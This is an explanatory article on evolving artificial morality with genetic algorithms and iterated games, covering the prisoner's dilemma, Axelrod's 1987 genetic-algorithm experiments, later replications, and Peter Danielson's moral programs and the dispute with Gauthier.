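# Evolving artificial morality with genetic algorithms and iterated games

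## The games and the method of artificial evolution

Artificial morality is the attempt to build artificial agents that act as if they were moral agents. One method, borrowed from biology, is to evolve them. A researcher fills a simulated population with simple strategies, has them play a game against one another for points, copies the ones that score well, alters a few of the copies at random, and repeats this over many generations. In many such simulations the surviving strategies cooperate, split resources evenly or penalise cheats, even though nobody wrote a moral rule into the program. Since the 1980s researchers have debated how well this result explains human morality and how useful it is for producing well-behaved machines.

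The work is based on game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, and more directly on evolutionary game theory, where payoffs represent reproductive success. Strategies that earn more leave more copies, so the players in an evolutionary model don't need to reason at all. The copying can represent genetic inheritance, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) points out that it can equally represent changes in beliefs and norms, as when people imitate a neighbour who is doing well.

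### The prisoner's dilemma

Most of the experiments use the prisoner's dilemma or a variant of it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), the game is usually credited to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation, an American institute for military strategy, who in 1950 persuaded two colleagues to play it a hundred times in a row. The mathematician Albert Tucker supplied the story, in which two accomplices sit in separate cells and each can either stay silent (cooperating with the other prisoner) or confess (defecting).

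The political scientist Robert Axelrod, whose experiments made the game famous outside mathematics, used payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. *Background to Axelrod's Tournament*, in the manual for the Axelrod software library, which replays such games, converts these payoffs into prison terms by setting a player's points equal to five minus the years served. If both prisoners stay silent, each serves two years. If only one confesses, that prisoner goes free and the other serves five. If both confess, each serves four. In the table, the row player's points come first.

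| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **You defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other player cooperates, defecting earns 5 points and cooperating earns 3. If the other player defects, defecting earns 1 and cooperating earns 0. Defecting earns more points in both cases, so a player who cares only about points doesn't need to guess what the other will do. Two players who reason this way get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

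Game theorists label the four payoffs T (the temptation to defect, here 5), R (the reward for mutual cooperation, 3), P (the punishment for mutual defection, 1) and S (the sucker's payoff, 0). Any game with T > R > P > S is a prisoner's dilemma. For repeated play, they usually also require R to exceed the average of T and S, so that two players cannot do better than steady cooperation by taking turns exploiting each other. Axelrod's payoffs narrowly meet this condition, since R is 3 and the average of T and S is 2.5.

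Philosophers noticed the game because each player has a move that benefits the other, and both players would want that move to be made by both. David Gauthier, who tried to derive morality from rational self-interest, was among those who thought this revealed something about what morality is.

### What repetition changes

In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, the same two players play repeatedly, and each move can depend on earlier ones. A strategy is a rule that gives a move for every possible history of play.

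Repetition alone does not lead to cooperation if both players know which round is the last. Both defect in that round because there are no later rounds in which defection could be punished. Since they will defect in the last round whatever happens before it, they have no reason to cooperate in the second-to-last round either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. García and van Veelen (2018), in *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, explain this argument and the usual way to avoid the problem, which is to make the end uncertain. After every round, another follows with probability w, so the expected number of rounds is 1/(1 − w).

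Tit for Tat, which won both of Axelrod's computer tournaments, cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. If everyone in a population plays it, a newcomer might do better with a different strategy, depending on the newcomer's expected total payoff. The second round happens with probability w, the third with probability w², and so on, so this total is the sum of the newcomer's payoffs in each round, weighted by the probability that the round happens.

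| Newcomer's play against Tit for Tat | Points, round by round | Expected total |
|---|---|---|
| Tit for Tat | 3, 3, 3, 3 … | 3/(1 − w) |
| Permanent defection | 5, 1, 1, 1 … | 5 + w/(1 − w) |
| Alternation, starting with defection | 5, 0, 5, 0 … | 5/(1 − w²) |

Tit for Tat resists permanent defection when 3/(1 − w) is at least 5 + w/(1 − w). Multiplying through by 1 − w gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4w, so w must be at least 1/2. Against alternation the condition is 3/(1 − w) ≥ 5/(1 − w²), which reduces to 3(1 + w) ≥ 5, so w must be at least 2/3. The second condition is stricter. At w = 0.6, a Tit for Tat player in this population expects 7.5 points, a permanent defector 6.5 and an alternator about 7.8.

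Checking these two rivals is enough to determine whether any strategy can outscore Tit for Tat in a population of Tit for Tat players. Tit for Tat reacts only to the last move, so a newcomer always faces a Tit for Tat player that is about to either cooperate or defect. Because the chance of another round, w, is also constant, some best strategy makes the same move every time the same position comes up. That leaves permanent cooperation, which ties, and the two deviations in the table. With Axelrod's payoffs, no strategy can outscore Tit for Tat once w reaches 2/3, an average of three rounds. For other payoffs, w must be at least as large as both (T − R)/(T − P) and (T − R)/(R − S).

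Permanent defection can also resist invasion, for any value of w. A lone Tit for Tat player among defectors loses a point in the first round and scores the same as they do afterwards. Repetition makes cooperation possible but doesn't make it likely, so a theory of evolved cooperation has to explain how a population moves from defection to cooperation.

### Evolutionary stability

A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once it is common, no rare alternative can invade. The biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price brought the idea into wide use in 1973. Formally, one of two conditions must hold for every alternative. Either the alternative scores less against the common strategy than the common strategy scores against itself, or those two scores are equal and the common strategy scores more against the alternative than the alternative scores against itself. The second condition covers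 alternatives that have no disadvantage while rare and might otherwise spread.

Tit for Tat fails the second clause. Unconditional cooperators score the same as Tit for Tat, both against Tit for Tat and against each other, so their numbers can drift upward by chance. Because they never retaliate, defectors can exploit them. At w = 0.9, a permanent defector scores 14 points against a Tit for Tat player and 50 against an unconditional cooperator, while everyone else scores 30. Once unconditional cooperators exceed four-ninths of the population, a rare defector outscores everyone else. García and van Veelen call this an indirect invasion and report that, with enough repetition, no strategy in the game is immune to it. In what follows, "stable" therefore often has the weaker meaning used in the previous calculation, that no newcomer does strictly better.

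García and Traulsen (2025) note in *Picking strategies in games of cooperation* that a stability test identifies states a population would not leave, but not how the population might reach them. Explaining that requires a model of how the population changes over time.

### One generation of a genetic algorithm

A genetic algorithm is a search method that encodes candidates as strings, copies the fittest, recombines and mutates the copies, and repeats. The computer scientist John Holland developed the method. In *Evolving New Strategies*, Axelrod (1987) applied it to the iterated prisoner's dilemma, using strings of seventy letters. A three-letter string is enough to show how the method works.

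Each strategy is written as three letters, with C for cooperate and D for defect. The first letter is the opening move, the second is the reply to cooperation, and the third is the reply to defection. Tit for Tat is therefore CCD, one of eight possible strings. In this example, the four randomly chosen strings below do not include Tit for Tat, and each plays five rounds against each of the others for Axelrod's payoffs.

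| String | Behaviour | Total score |
|---|---|---|
| CDD | Cooperates once, then always defects | 51 |
| DCD | Tit for Tat, but opens with defection | 40 |
| DCC | Defects once, then always cooperates | 32 |
| CCC | Always cooperates | 27 |

Each string's score is its fitness, which determines how many copies it leaves. In the first step, selection, a simple rule lets only strings scoring above the average of 37.5 become parents, so CDD and DCD reproduce and the two more trusting strings disappear.

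The next step is recombination, or crossover, in which the program cuts both parents at the same place and swaps their tails. A cut after the first letter turns C|DD and D|CD into CCD (Tit for Tat) and DDD (permanent defection), neither of which was in the population just before. A second mating, cut after the second letter, produces copies of the parents because both end in D, and brings the population back to four.

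All the surviving strings now end in D, so none answers defection with cooperation. Selection and crossover alone could never restore that reply, because crossover can only rearrange letters that the parents carry. Mutation flips an occasional letter at random, so it could restore the reply by turning CDD into CDC.

When the four new strings play one another, permanent defection scores 39, DCD, which opens with defection, scores 34, Tit for Tat scores 26 and the mutant scores 21. Tit for Tat is below the average of 30, so the same rule would eliminate it at once. Its score is low because of its opponents. A match against a second copy of itself would alone have earned it 15 points. Fitness in these games depends on who else is in the population, which is why scores can fall for many generations before reciprocators meet one another, and why real experiments use more than four strings.

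Researchers still use the method. *Evolution of strategies in iterated games*, from 2026, combines genetic search with deep reinforcement learning, in which neural networks adjust their behaviour in response to rewards.

### Replicator dynamics

The other standard model dispenses with strings. Replicator dynamics are equations in which a strategy's share of a population grows when it scores above the population average. If x is a strategy's share, f its fitness and f̄ the average fitness, the share changes at the rate

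x × (f − f̄).

A version that updates once per generation multiplies each strategy's share of the population by f/f̄, its average payoff divided by the population's. If half the population cooperates at the start of the single-round dilemma, cooperators average 1.5 points and defectors 3. The overall average is 2.25, so the cooperators' share falls from a half to a third, then to about 18 per cent and 6 per cent in the next two generations. Cooperation declines towards extinction from any mixed starting point.

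When the repeated game at w = 0.9 replaces the single round, and Tit for Tat competes with permanent defection, the outcome depends on the initial mix of the population. Tit for Tat earns more than defection and spreads if it starts with more than one-seventeenth of the population, and dies out if it starts with less.

The equations cannot produce the first Tit for Tat player. The rate of change is a multiple of x, so a strategy with a share of zero stays at zero. Replicator dynamics only redistribute shares among the strategies the modeller has included, whereas in the toy genetic algorithm Tit for Tat appeared in a population that lacked it. García and Traulsen observe that modellers typically pick these strategies by hand, and warn that the choice can bias the result. The equations are clearer, however, because a mathematician can often solve them or prove where they lead, while a genetic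 algorithm yields a record of particular runs, each affected by chance.

### Reciprocity and kinship

Tit for Tat is a case of direct reciprocity, helping those who have helped you. In a simplified dilemma, the helper loses c and the recipient gains a larger amount b. Both thresholds for Tit for Tat then equal c/b, so w, the chance of meeting again, must be greater than c/b.

Indirect reciprocity is helping those who have a reputation for helping others. Third parties return the help, so the helper and the recipient need never meet again, but somebody has to observe the act and tell others. In the simplest models the condition has the same form, with the probability of knowing the other player's reputation in place of w.

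Kin selection does not require the recipient to return the help. A gene that makes its carrier help relatives can spread because those relatives may carry the same gene. The degree of relatedness must exceed c/b, a condition called Hamilton's rule. Full siblings have a relatedness of one half and first cousins of one eighth, which is why the biologist J. B. S. Haldane remarked that he would jump into a river to save two brothers or eight cousins.

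### Why machine ethicists took an interest

Researchers in machine ethics try to build moral decision-making into computers and robots. In *Artificial Morality* (2005), Allen, Smit and Wallach sorted the field's methods into top-down, bottom-up and hybrid approaches. A top-down designer starts from an ethical theory, such as utilitarianism or Kant's categorical imperative, and programs the machine to rank its options accordingly. A bottom-up designer sets up conditions in which acceptable behaviour can develop through learning or evolution.

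Interest in the second approach came largely from problems with the first. In *Why Machine Ethics?*, Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006) complained that philosophers' principles often recommend incompatible actions, or none, and that some are impossible to compute because the consequences of any action continue without limit. They listed genetic algorithms among the bottom-up strategies worth exploring, and traced attempts to give machines ethical capacities back to the virtuous robots that the philosopher Peter Danielson designed for simulated games. More recently, Stenseke argued in a doctoral thesis at Lund University that moral machines should develop from the bottom up.

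Artificial evolution requires someone to decide what counts as fitness. Wallach (2007) asked how anyone would specify the survival of the "most moral". He added that greed may be essential to evolution, in which case evolved agents would lose the freedom from greed that might otherwise give machines an advantage over people. Simulations built on the prisoner's dilemma avoid having to define moral fitness by rewarding only points, so cooperation evolves in them only if it scores well.

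## Axelrod's genetic algorithm of 1987

People had written all the strategies in Axelrod's two tournaments, including Tit for Tat. Axelrod then tested whether a genetic algorithm starting from random strings could find strategies as good. In *The Evolution of Strategies in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (1987), later adapted as *Evolving New Strategies*, he reported that it usually could, and that it sometimes found strategies that scored better by being less cooperative.

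### From three rounds of memory to seventy genes

One round of the prisoner's dilemma has four possible outcomes, which Axelrod labelled by the payoff the strategy receives: R (both cooperated), S (only the other player defected), T (only the strategy defected) or P (both defected). Three rounds therefore have 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible histories. A strategy that remembers three rounds needs a reply to each history, either cooperate (C) or defect (D), and these replies are its first 64 genes.

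Mitchell (1995), in *Genetic Algorithms*, explains the encoding by starting with a memory of one round. If the outcomes are listed in the order R, S, T, P, Tit for Tat is the string CDCD, since it copies the other player's last move. With three rounds of memory, and the histories listed so that the latest outcome changes fastest, Tit for Tat is CDCD written sixteen times.

The gene number for a given history is 16 times the oldest outcome, plus 4 times the middle one, plus the latest, plus 1, where R counts as 0, S as 1, T as 2 and P as 3. The history RRS, in which the other player defects after two rounds of mutual cooperation, gives 0 + 0 + 1 + 1, or gene 2. The table shows the histories for five genes, the reply to each that the vast majority of the evolved strategies shared, and Axelrod's name for that reply.

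| Gene | History, oldest round first | Reply | Name |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | RRR: both cooperate three times | C | Don't rock the boat |
| 2 | RRS: both cooperate twice, then the other player defects | D | Be provocable |
| 17 | SRR: the other player defects, then both cooperate twice | C | Forget |
| 37 | TSR: the strategy defects, then the other player does, then both cooperate | C | Accept an apology |
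| 64 | PPP: both defect three times | D | Accept a rut |

A new game has no history, so the remaining six genes encode an assumed one, consisting of each player's move in each of three rounds before the start. If all six are C, the assumed history is RRR and gene 1 determines the opening move. If that move is C and the other player defects, the history becomes RRS, made up of two assumed rounds and a real one, and gene 2 determines the next move. After three real rounds, the assumed history no longer directly affects the player's moves.

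Seventy genes with two possible values each allow 2⁷⁰ strings, or about 10²¹. A computer checking a hundred of them a second since the beginning of the universe would have covered about 4 per cent. The chapter's figure of less than one per cent is too low. But many of these strings play identically. A string that assumes a past of mutual cooperation and plays exactly like Tit for Tat uses only 16 of its 64 reply genes. It always copies the other player's previous move, so the 48 histories in which it did something else never occur.

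### Eight fixed opponents

The evolving strategies played against eight of the 62 entries from the second tournament. Axelrod had found that a strategy's results against these eight accounted for 98 per cent of the variation in tournament scores. Tit for Tat was not one of them. Fitness was a strategy's weighted average score against the eight, with the weights chosen to represent the whole tournament as closely as possible.

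Each population had twenty strategies, and each strategy played 151 rounds against each representative. A strategy with an average score got one mating, a strategy one standard deviation above the average got two, and a strategy one standard deviation below got none. Ten matings with two offspring each kept the population at twenty. On average, each string underwent one crossover and half a mutation per generation. Axelrod carried out forty runs of fifty generations each under identical conditions. As Mitchell points out, each run therefore tested only a thousand strings.

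In most runs, the median member of the final population did about as well as Tit for Tat, which scores 428 against these opponents. Unbroken mutual cooperation over 151 rounds earns 453. The evolved strategies made the same choice as Tit for Tat would have 95 per cent of the time. Most of them cooperated almost completely with seven of the eight representatives but, like Tit for Tat, did poorly against the eighth, ADJUSTER, which varies its rate of defection to try to exploit the other player.

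They were probably not exact copies of Tit for Tat, though. Genes 17 and 37 apply to histories in which the strategy cooperates right after a round where only the other player defected, which Tit for Tat never does. Since most evolved strategies had the same replies in these genes, such histories must have come up often enough to affect scores. Many of the strategies therefore probably cooperated after some defections.

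The algorithm copied strings that earned points and did not measure cooperation. Cooperating was a good way to earn points against most of these opponents, but in eleven of the forty runs the algorithm found a strategy that earned more.

### How some strategies beat Tit for Tat

The median strategy in those eleven runs scored more than 450. These populations defected on the first move, and sometimes on the second, then used the opponent's response to decide what to do next. They exploited one of the eight representatives but, as a result, achieved somewhat less cooperation with two others. According to Axelrod, no strategy that people had submitted to the tournament could do this.

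A constructed example shows how seventy genes can encode such a strategy. Let the assumed history be PPP and gene 64 be D, so that the strategy opens with defection. If the opponent opens with cooperation, the history becomes PPT. Gene 63 is C, so the strategy cooperates in the second round and the opponent's move decides what follows:

- If the opponent retaliates, the history is PTS. Gene 58 is C, and the strategy cooperates again.
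- If the opponent cooperates despite the defection, the history is PTR. Gene 57 is D, and the strategy defects again.

Against Tit for Tat, the first three outcomes are T, S and R. The next three histories are TSR, SRR and RRR, and genes 37, 17 and 1 from the table keep both players cooperating for the rest of the game. The opening defection costs the strategy one point, because it earns 5 and 0 in the first two rounds instead of 3 and 3. Every defection against an opponent that never retaliates gains two points. The same forgiving replies that help reciprocators restore cooperation can therefore limit the loss from testing whether an opponent can be exploited.

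A population of reciprocators is unlikely to discover this by small steps. If a mutant opens with defection but otherwise copies the other player's last move, it and Tit for Tat take turns defecting, and the mutant scores 380 points over 151 rounds instead of 453. The opening defection helps only if the mutant already has other genes that make use of the response. Axelrod, who had not expected evolution to do much better than Tit for Tat, concluded that reciprocity was a local maximum in this environment. Better strategies existed, but a population that had settled on reciprocity could easily become trapped there. The forty repetitions revealed the alternative, which a biologist observing a single natural population might never discover.

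Chance also affected the six genes for the assumed past, which became uniform early in each run but had different values in different runs. No particular assumption was necessary, but the other genes could adapt more easily once the whole population shared one.

Axelrod did not consider the exploiters better than Tit for Tat in general. The strategy they exploited remained equally common throughout the experiment, however many points it lost. If it could have died out, the exploiters would have destroyed the source of their advantage. Mitchell describes them as specialists and Tit for Tat as a generalist. Later researchers trained strategies against much larger collections of opponents. In *The Exploitation of Cooperation in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Darwen and Yao examined whether evolved strategies remained effective outside their own population.

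### Sexual and asexual reproduction

To test the value of having two parents, Axelrod did another forty runs in which each offspring inherited its genes from only one. Most of these populations did about as well as Tit for Tat, but only five of the forty passed 450 points, compared with eleven of the forty runs with two parents.

Axelrod concluded that sexual reproduction helps the search. The explanation is plausible, because an exploiter needs several genes that are useful only together, and crossover can combine genes from different parents. Holland's more general building-block hypothesis is that genetic algorithms work by joining short, successful pieces of strings into better ones, but Mitchell presents it as a supposition that researchers had yet to establish. The evidence from the eighty runs is also thin. The difference between runs with and without sexual reproduction just passes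 the one-tailed test that Axelrod used, with a p-value of about 0.047, but a two-tailed test gives about 0.09.

### When the strategies play one another

In a further experiment, Axelrod removed the eight representatives and had each of the twenty strategies play the other nineteen, so the opponents changed as the population evolved. In the ten runs, cooperation typically declined at first, began to recover after ten or twenty generations, and then spread widely.

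Cooperation declined because random strategies mostly ignore their opponent's earlier moves. Against such opponents, defection scores higher, as it does in a single round, so the strings that defect more leave more copies. As these strings multiply, they meet one another more often, and scores fall towards 1 point a round.

A simplified calculation shows why a few reciprocators can reverse the decline. If two Tit for Tat players live among eighteen permanent defectors, each Tit for Tat player earns 453 points against the other and 150 against each defector, an average of about 166. A defector earns 155 against each Tit for Tat player and 151 against each fellow defector, an average of just over 151. A lone Tit for Tat player would average only 150, slightly less than the defectors, so cooperation needs two reciprocators to start spreading in a population of twenty.

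Each game lasted 151 rounds, but the strategies remembered only the previous three, so they could not treat the last round differently. Players who can recognize the last round may reason that they should defect in it, and then in every earlier round. Hoffmann (2000), in *Twenty Years on*, a review of research that followed Axelrod's, describes simulations by Nachbar in which the players' memories covered the entire game. Those populations converged on mutual defection in games of two and six rounds.

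The reciprocity that evolves in such experiments can also be stronger for defection than for cooperation. Hoffmann reports that in Miller's simulations, which had a similar design, about 70 per cent of the final behavioural traits answered defection with defection, but only about 44 per cent answered cooperation with cooperation.

### Whether niceness lasts

Axelrod's companion website does not include the program's source code, so anyone relying on it to test the result has to rebuild the experiment. Hourigan and Eck represented strategies differently in *The Genetic Algorithm, the Evolution of Cooperation, and "Niceness"*, a paper based on a 2004 undergraduate thesis. Each strategy was a simple machine (an automaton) with twenty internal states. Each state specifies a move, which state follows if the other player cooperates, and which follows if the other player defects.

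In each generation, every pair among a hundred automata played a hundred rounds. Averaged over a hundred trials, cooperation dipped during the first fifty generations and then rose to about 450,000 mutually cooperative rounds per generation, out of a possible 495,000. The fall and recovery that Axelrod observed therefore did not depend on the seventy-gene encoding.

"Niceness", Axelrod's term for never being the first to defect, was less durable. During one run of 5,000 generations, the proportion of nice automata swung repeatedly between nearly zero and nearly 100 per cent. Hourigan and Eck suspected that nice populations were losing the ability to retaliate, which selection cannot maintain when nobody defects. They tested how reliably the automata retaliated against a sudden defection, and found that this ability could drift even while nearly all of them were nice. Such drift allows the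 indirect invasion that makes Tit for Tat vulnerable in theory.

They then made 15 per cent of the population permanent defectors in every generation, which put nice automata that failed to retaliate at a disadvantage. In the run they present, niceness stabilised around generation 1,685, near its new maximum of 85 per cent. In some other runs it never appeared, perhaps because the population contained nothing close to a nice strategy.

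Migration solved that problem. Hourigan and Eck arranged twelve populations, all with the added defectors, in a ring and let neighbours exchange members. Only some populations became nice without migration. When members could migrate, one population stabilised by generation 80 and niceness spread around the ring in both directions, reaching the last population by generation 800.

Several of these findings come from single runs, so the exact generation numbers mean little. The instability has more support, because Hoffmann had already found alternating periods of cooperation and defection in simulations lasting thousands of generations. He traced them to unconditional cooperators drifting into populations of reciprocators. Axelrod's runs stopped after fifty generations, too early to tell whether the recovery of cooperation would last.

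### Letting memory evolve

Axelrod's strategies remembered three rounds. In 1991 the physicist Kristian Lindgren published a model in which strategies could evolve longer memories. Arthur, in *Simple Dynamics with Rich Implications*, describes the model's population as fixed in size, with every strategy playing every other. Successful strategies replicate and poor ones die out. Players occasionally make mistakes, and some mutations let a strategy consider moves further back in the game.

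A longer memory need not change behaviour immediately. Tit for Tat plays the same way whether it is encoded as four letters or as those four letters written sixteen times, but the longer string has more genes that later mutations can alter separately. According to Hoffmann, the players in Lindgren's simulation increasingly adopted strategies with longer memories, which allowed more complex behaviour.

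Shannon (1998), in *Generic Behavior in the Lindgren Non-Spatial Model of Iterated Two Player Games*, re-examined Lindgren's model and found punctuated equilibrium, long periods of stability interrupted by rapid change, across a wide range of settings. A population that looks stable may therefore still change rapidly. The pattern did not appear in control experiments without adaptation, so random drift alone does not explain it. In a later variant of the model that represented strategies as automata, Lindgren reported that a very robust, error-correcting strategy evolved.

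### Making cooperation part of the reward

All these experiments selected strategies based on their own scores. *Evolutionary Optimization of Cooperative Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Finocchiaro and Mathias, 2020) compared six definitions of fitness, two of which explicitly rewarded mutual cooperation.

| Type | What selection favoured |
|---|---|
| Self | A high score |
| Min-Diff | A small difference between the two players' scores |
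| Selfish | A high score and a low score for the opponent |
| Communal | High scores for both players |
| Cooperative | A high score and frequent mutual cooperation |
| Selfless | A high score for the opponent and frequent mutual cooperation |

When strategies are judged on two goals, one may do better on the first and another on the second. The algorithm first keeps each strategy that no rival beats on one goal while at least equalling it on the other. Finocchiaro and Mathias evolved each type for 5,000 generations in 32 separate runs, using four ways of encoding strategies, including Axelrod's seventy-gene string. Some populations trained against seventeen standard strategies and others against their own members. The evolved players then entered a thousand tournaments in which only their own points counted.

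A Cooperative type that used Axelrod's encoding and had evolved against its own population earned the highest average score. Cooperative types took six of the top fifteen places. Selecting partly for mutual cooperation thus produced strategies that could win on points alone. This may be because the additional goal protects cooperative strings in early generations, when selection for points alone tends to favour defectors.

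When Finocchiaro and Mathias selected only for mutual cooperation, the resulting players performed so poorly that the paper omits their results. Rewarding only mutual cooperation gives a strategy no credit for limiting its losses against a defector.

The choice of opponents also favoured players that could establish cooperation. Eight of the seventeen standard strategies never defect first, and all of these except the unconditional cooperator retaliate in some way. The advantage disappeared when Finocchiaro and Mathias gave every move a 5 per cent chance of flipping during both training and testing. All five of the best strategies then came from the Self and Selfish types, probably because accidental defections interrupted long stretches of mutual cooperation.

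## Danielson's moral robots

In Axelrod's tournaments, cooperation served a player's self-interest because the same two players met repeatedly and could punish each other. The Canadian philosopher Peter Danielson asked whether it could also do so in a game played only once. For his book *Artificial Morality* (1992), he wrote small programs that could inspect one another before moving, and entered them in tournaments of the prisoner's dilemma and similar games. His moral programs outscored the amoral ones, but the most successful moral programs also exploited programs that cooperated unconditionally.

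### Gauthier's constrained maximizer

Danielson was developing an idea of David Gauthier's. In *The Incompleat Egoist*, Gauthier (1983) distinguished parametric choices, in which the chooser treats the circumstances as fixed, from strategic choices, in which the circumstances include other people who are adapting their choices to the chooser's. He argued that egoism works for parametric choices but fails for strategic ones, where egoists get less of what they want than some non-egoists do. He took moral principles to be rules for strategic choice, and thought rational people would follow them when they expect others to do the same.

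In his later book *Morals by Agreement*, Gauthier called such a person a constrained maximizer. A constrained maximizer cooperates in a single game when it expects the other player to cooperate, while a straightforward maximizer defects. Gauthier accepted that defecting brings a higher payoff once the other player has decided to cooperate. But he argued that it is better to be a constrained maximizer, because people can often tell what sort of person they are dealing with, and they offer a constrained maximizer chances to cooperate that a straightforward maximizer never gets.

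Whether this is enough depends on three quantities. Let r be the proportion of constrained maximizers in the population, p the chance that two of them recognise each other and cooperate, and q the chance that one of them mistakes a straightforward maximizer for a cooperator. All other meetings end in mutual defection. The expected payoffs are then:

- constrained maximizer: P + rp(R − P) − (1 − r)q(P − S)
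- straightforward maximizer: P + rq(T − P)

With Axelrod's payoffs, these become 1 + 2rp − (1 − r)q and 1 + 4rq, so constraint does better when p/q is greater than (1 + 3r)/(2r).

Suppose that half the population are constrained maximizers, that they recognise each other 80 per cent of the time, and that they mistake a straightforward maximizer for one of their own 20 per cent of the time. Constrained maximizers then expect 1.7 points and straightforward maximizers 1.4. If constrained maximizers make that mistake 40 per cent of the time, they expect 1.6 points and straightforward maximizers 1.8. They also do worse at the original error rates if they are only a tenth of the population, expecting 0.98 points against 1.08. Like Tit for Tat, constrained maximizers need a minimum share of the population before they can spread.

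### Why Danielson used programs and single games

A critic can still ask why a constrained maximizer would go through with cooperating. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, the question is why a player who can see another's intention to cooperate should expect the other to act on it when the other would gain more by ignoring it. David Hume described a case of this kind long before game theory. Two farmers have corn that ripens on successive days, and each needs the other's help with the harvest. Whoever gets help first has no selfish reason to return it the next day. The neighbour foresees this and refuses to help, so both lose their crops. The farmer who helps first would need to know the rule by which the other will act, so it doesn't solve the problem that the other moves second and knows whether help was given.

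A program has such a rule and runs it as written. Danielson therefore asked which kind of agent to build, rather than which move to make, given the variety of agents it might meet. He wrote his agents in Prolog, a logic-based programming language, and each could read and run its opponent's code.

Danielson chose single games because he considered cooperation for the sake of later rounds, including Tit for Tat's, to be selfishness. Only a game with no future gain could show whether an agent was constraining itself. Philipps, a legal philosopher in Munich, responded to the book in *Artificial Morality and Artificial Law* (1994). He accepted the single game as a test but thought this too narrow a use of the word "morality". He also pointed to real bargains that have to work without enforcement. German courts did not officially permit plea bargains at the time, but lawyers and judges often made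 them, and a judge could ignore the deal after the defendant had confessed.

### Four agents in a tournament

Danielson's main agents differ in how much they need to know about the other player.

- The **unconditional cooperator** always cooperates, so it doesn't need to know anything.
- The **straightforward maximizer** makes whichever move pays more, taking the other's move as given. In a single prisoner's dilemma it always defects.
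- The **conditional cooperator**, which is Danielson's version of the constrained maximizer, cooperates with anyone who will cooperate with it and defects against everyone else.
- The **reciprocal cooperator** cooperates only if it has to. The other agent must be one that would cooperate in return for cooperation and defect in return for defection.

Philipps illustrates the last two with merchants. A conditionally cooperative merchant always sells at a fair price, while a reciprocally cooperative one sells at a fair price only to customers who bargain.

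The table applies Axelrod's payoffs to the results the encyclopedia describes. Each row shows what one agent earns against each opponent, including a copy of itself.

| | Unconditional | Maximizer | Conditional | Reciprocal | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Unconditional cooperator** | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |
| **Straightforward maximizer** | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| **Conditional cooperator** | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2.5 |
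| **Reciprocal cooperator** | 5 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The conditional cooperator beats the maximizer because it can cooperate with three of the four agents without letting the maximizer exploit it. The reciprocal cooperator does the same, and it outscores the conditional cooperator only because it also takes 5 points from the unconditional cooperator.

Danielson thought this exposed a gap in Gauthier's theory. If morality is supposed to follow from rational self-interest, a rational agent has no reason to cooperate with someone who will cooperate regardless. Gauthier replied that the reciprocal cooperator was a "moral monster".

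### The dispute over the moral monster

Danielson answered with the evolutionary argument that conditional cooperators indirectly support straightforward maximizers by supporting their prey, the unconditional cooperators. A population of reciprocal cooperators would get rid of both unconditional cooperators and maximizers. Gauthier had compared this to a farmer who kills all the rabbits to starve the foxes.

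Replicator dynamics partly support Danielson. If the four agents in the table start with equal shares, the unconditional cooperators and the maximizers both fall below 1 per cent within six generations. About 60 per cent of the population are then reciprocal cooperators and 39 per cent conditional cooperators. With almost no unconditional cooperators left to exploit, these two score almost the same and their shares level off.

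But conditional cooperators can defeat the maximizers without reciprocal cooperators. If the other three agents start with a third of the population each, the maximizers fall below 1 per cent after about fifteen generations, and unconditional cooperators survive as roughly a fifth of the population. This mix is vulnerable to the same indirect invasion as a population of Tit for Tat players. The unconditional cooperators' share can drift upward, and if it passes one half, a maximizer can invade. Reciprocal cooperators prevent this, but they do so by eliminating the harmless unconditional cooperators, even though the invasion may never happen.

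Philipps thought the argument lost its appeal when applied to people instead of rabbits. By the same reasoning, a state could remove asylum seekers to deprive neo-Nazis of targets. He also doubted that the reciprocal cooperator was the more rational of the two. Finding out whom one can exploit takes time, as does bargaining with people who expect to be exploited, and the tournament's payoffs do not account for that time. He cites the sociologist Max Weber's account of American department stores, whose fixed prices meant that customers did not have to haggle. According to Weber, the practice had religious and moral origins and was a great commercial success.

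### Chicken, and copying a successful principle

In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses face. If neither swerves, they crash. Mutual defection is therefore the worst result for both, and the order of payoffs is T > R > S > P instead of the prisoner's dilemma's T > R > P > S. Danielson insisted that Chicken matters as much to morality as the prisoner's dilemma. Philipps gives the example of two Dutch farmers behind a dike that needs strengthening before a storm. Each wants the other to do the work, but would rather do it alone than let the dike break.

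Swapping Axelrod's two lowest payoffs turns the prisoner's dilemma into Chicken, where a lone cooperator earns 1 point and mutual defectors earn 0. Against an agent that always defects, the unconditional cooperator therefore earns 1 point and the conditional cooperator earns nothing. Refusing to cooperate with a defector, which limits an agent's losses in the prisoner's dilemma, increases them in Chicken. Philipps compares the conditional cooperator in Chicken to a driver who enters a junction on a green light despite seeing another car approach from the side.

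The refusal can still work as a threat, because an opponent that reads the code and adjusts will cooperate to avoid the crash. But threats from less scrupulous agents can work for the same reason. Philipps describes a "bully" that defects against cooperators and cooperates with defectors. This would be foolish in the prisoner's dilemma, where the bully would earn 0 against every defector, but in Chicken it is the best reply to both types, earning 5 against cooperators and 1 against defectors. Philipps concluded that moral and rational behaviour coincide less often in Chicken, and that lawmakers may therefore have more reason to intervene in situations that resemble it.

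Danielson also proposed that agents should be able to test and copy one another's principles. The tournament table suggests that the moral monster benefits from exploitation only while its victims cannot learn. If the unconditional cooperator copies the top scorer, it becomes a second reciprocal cooperator and its average rises from 1.5 to 2.5. The original reciprocal cooperator loses its only victim, so its average falls from 3 to 2.5, level with the conditional cooperator's. In Chicken, copying can be harmful because a lone defector among unconditional cooperators earns 5 points a game, but if everyone copies it, everyone earns 0.

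### When each choice depends on the other

The table does not show how two conditional cooperators manage to cooperate, which is a problem if each program finds out what its opponent will do by running the opponent's code. The first program runs the second, which runs the first again, and so on without end, so neither makes a move.

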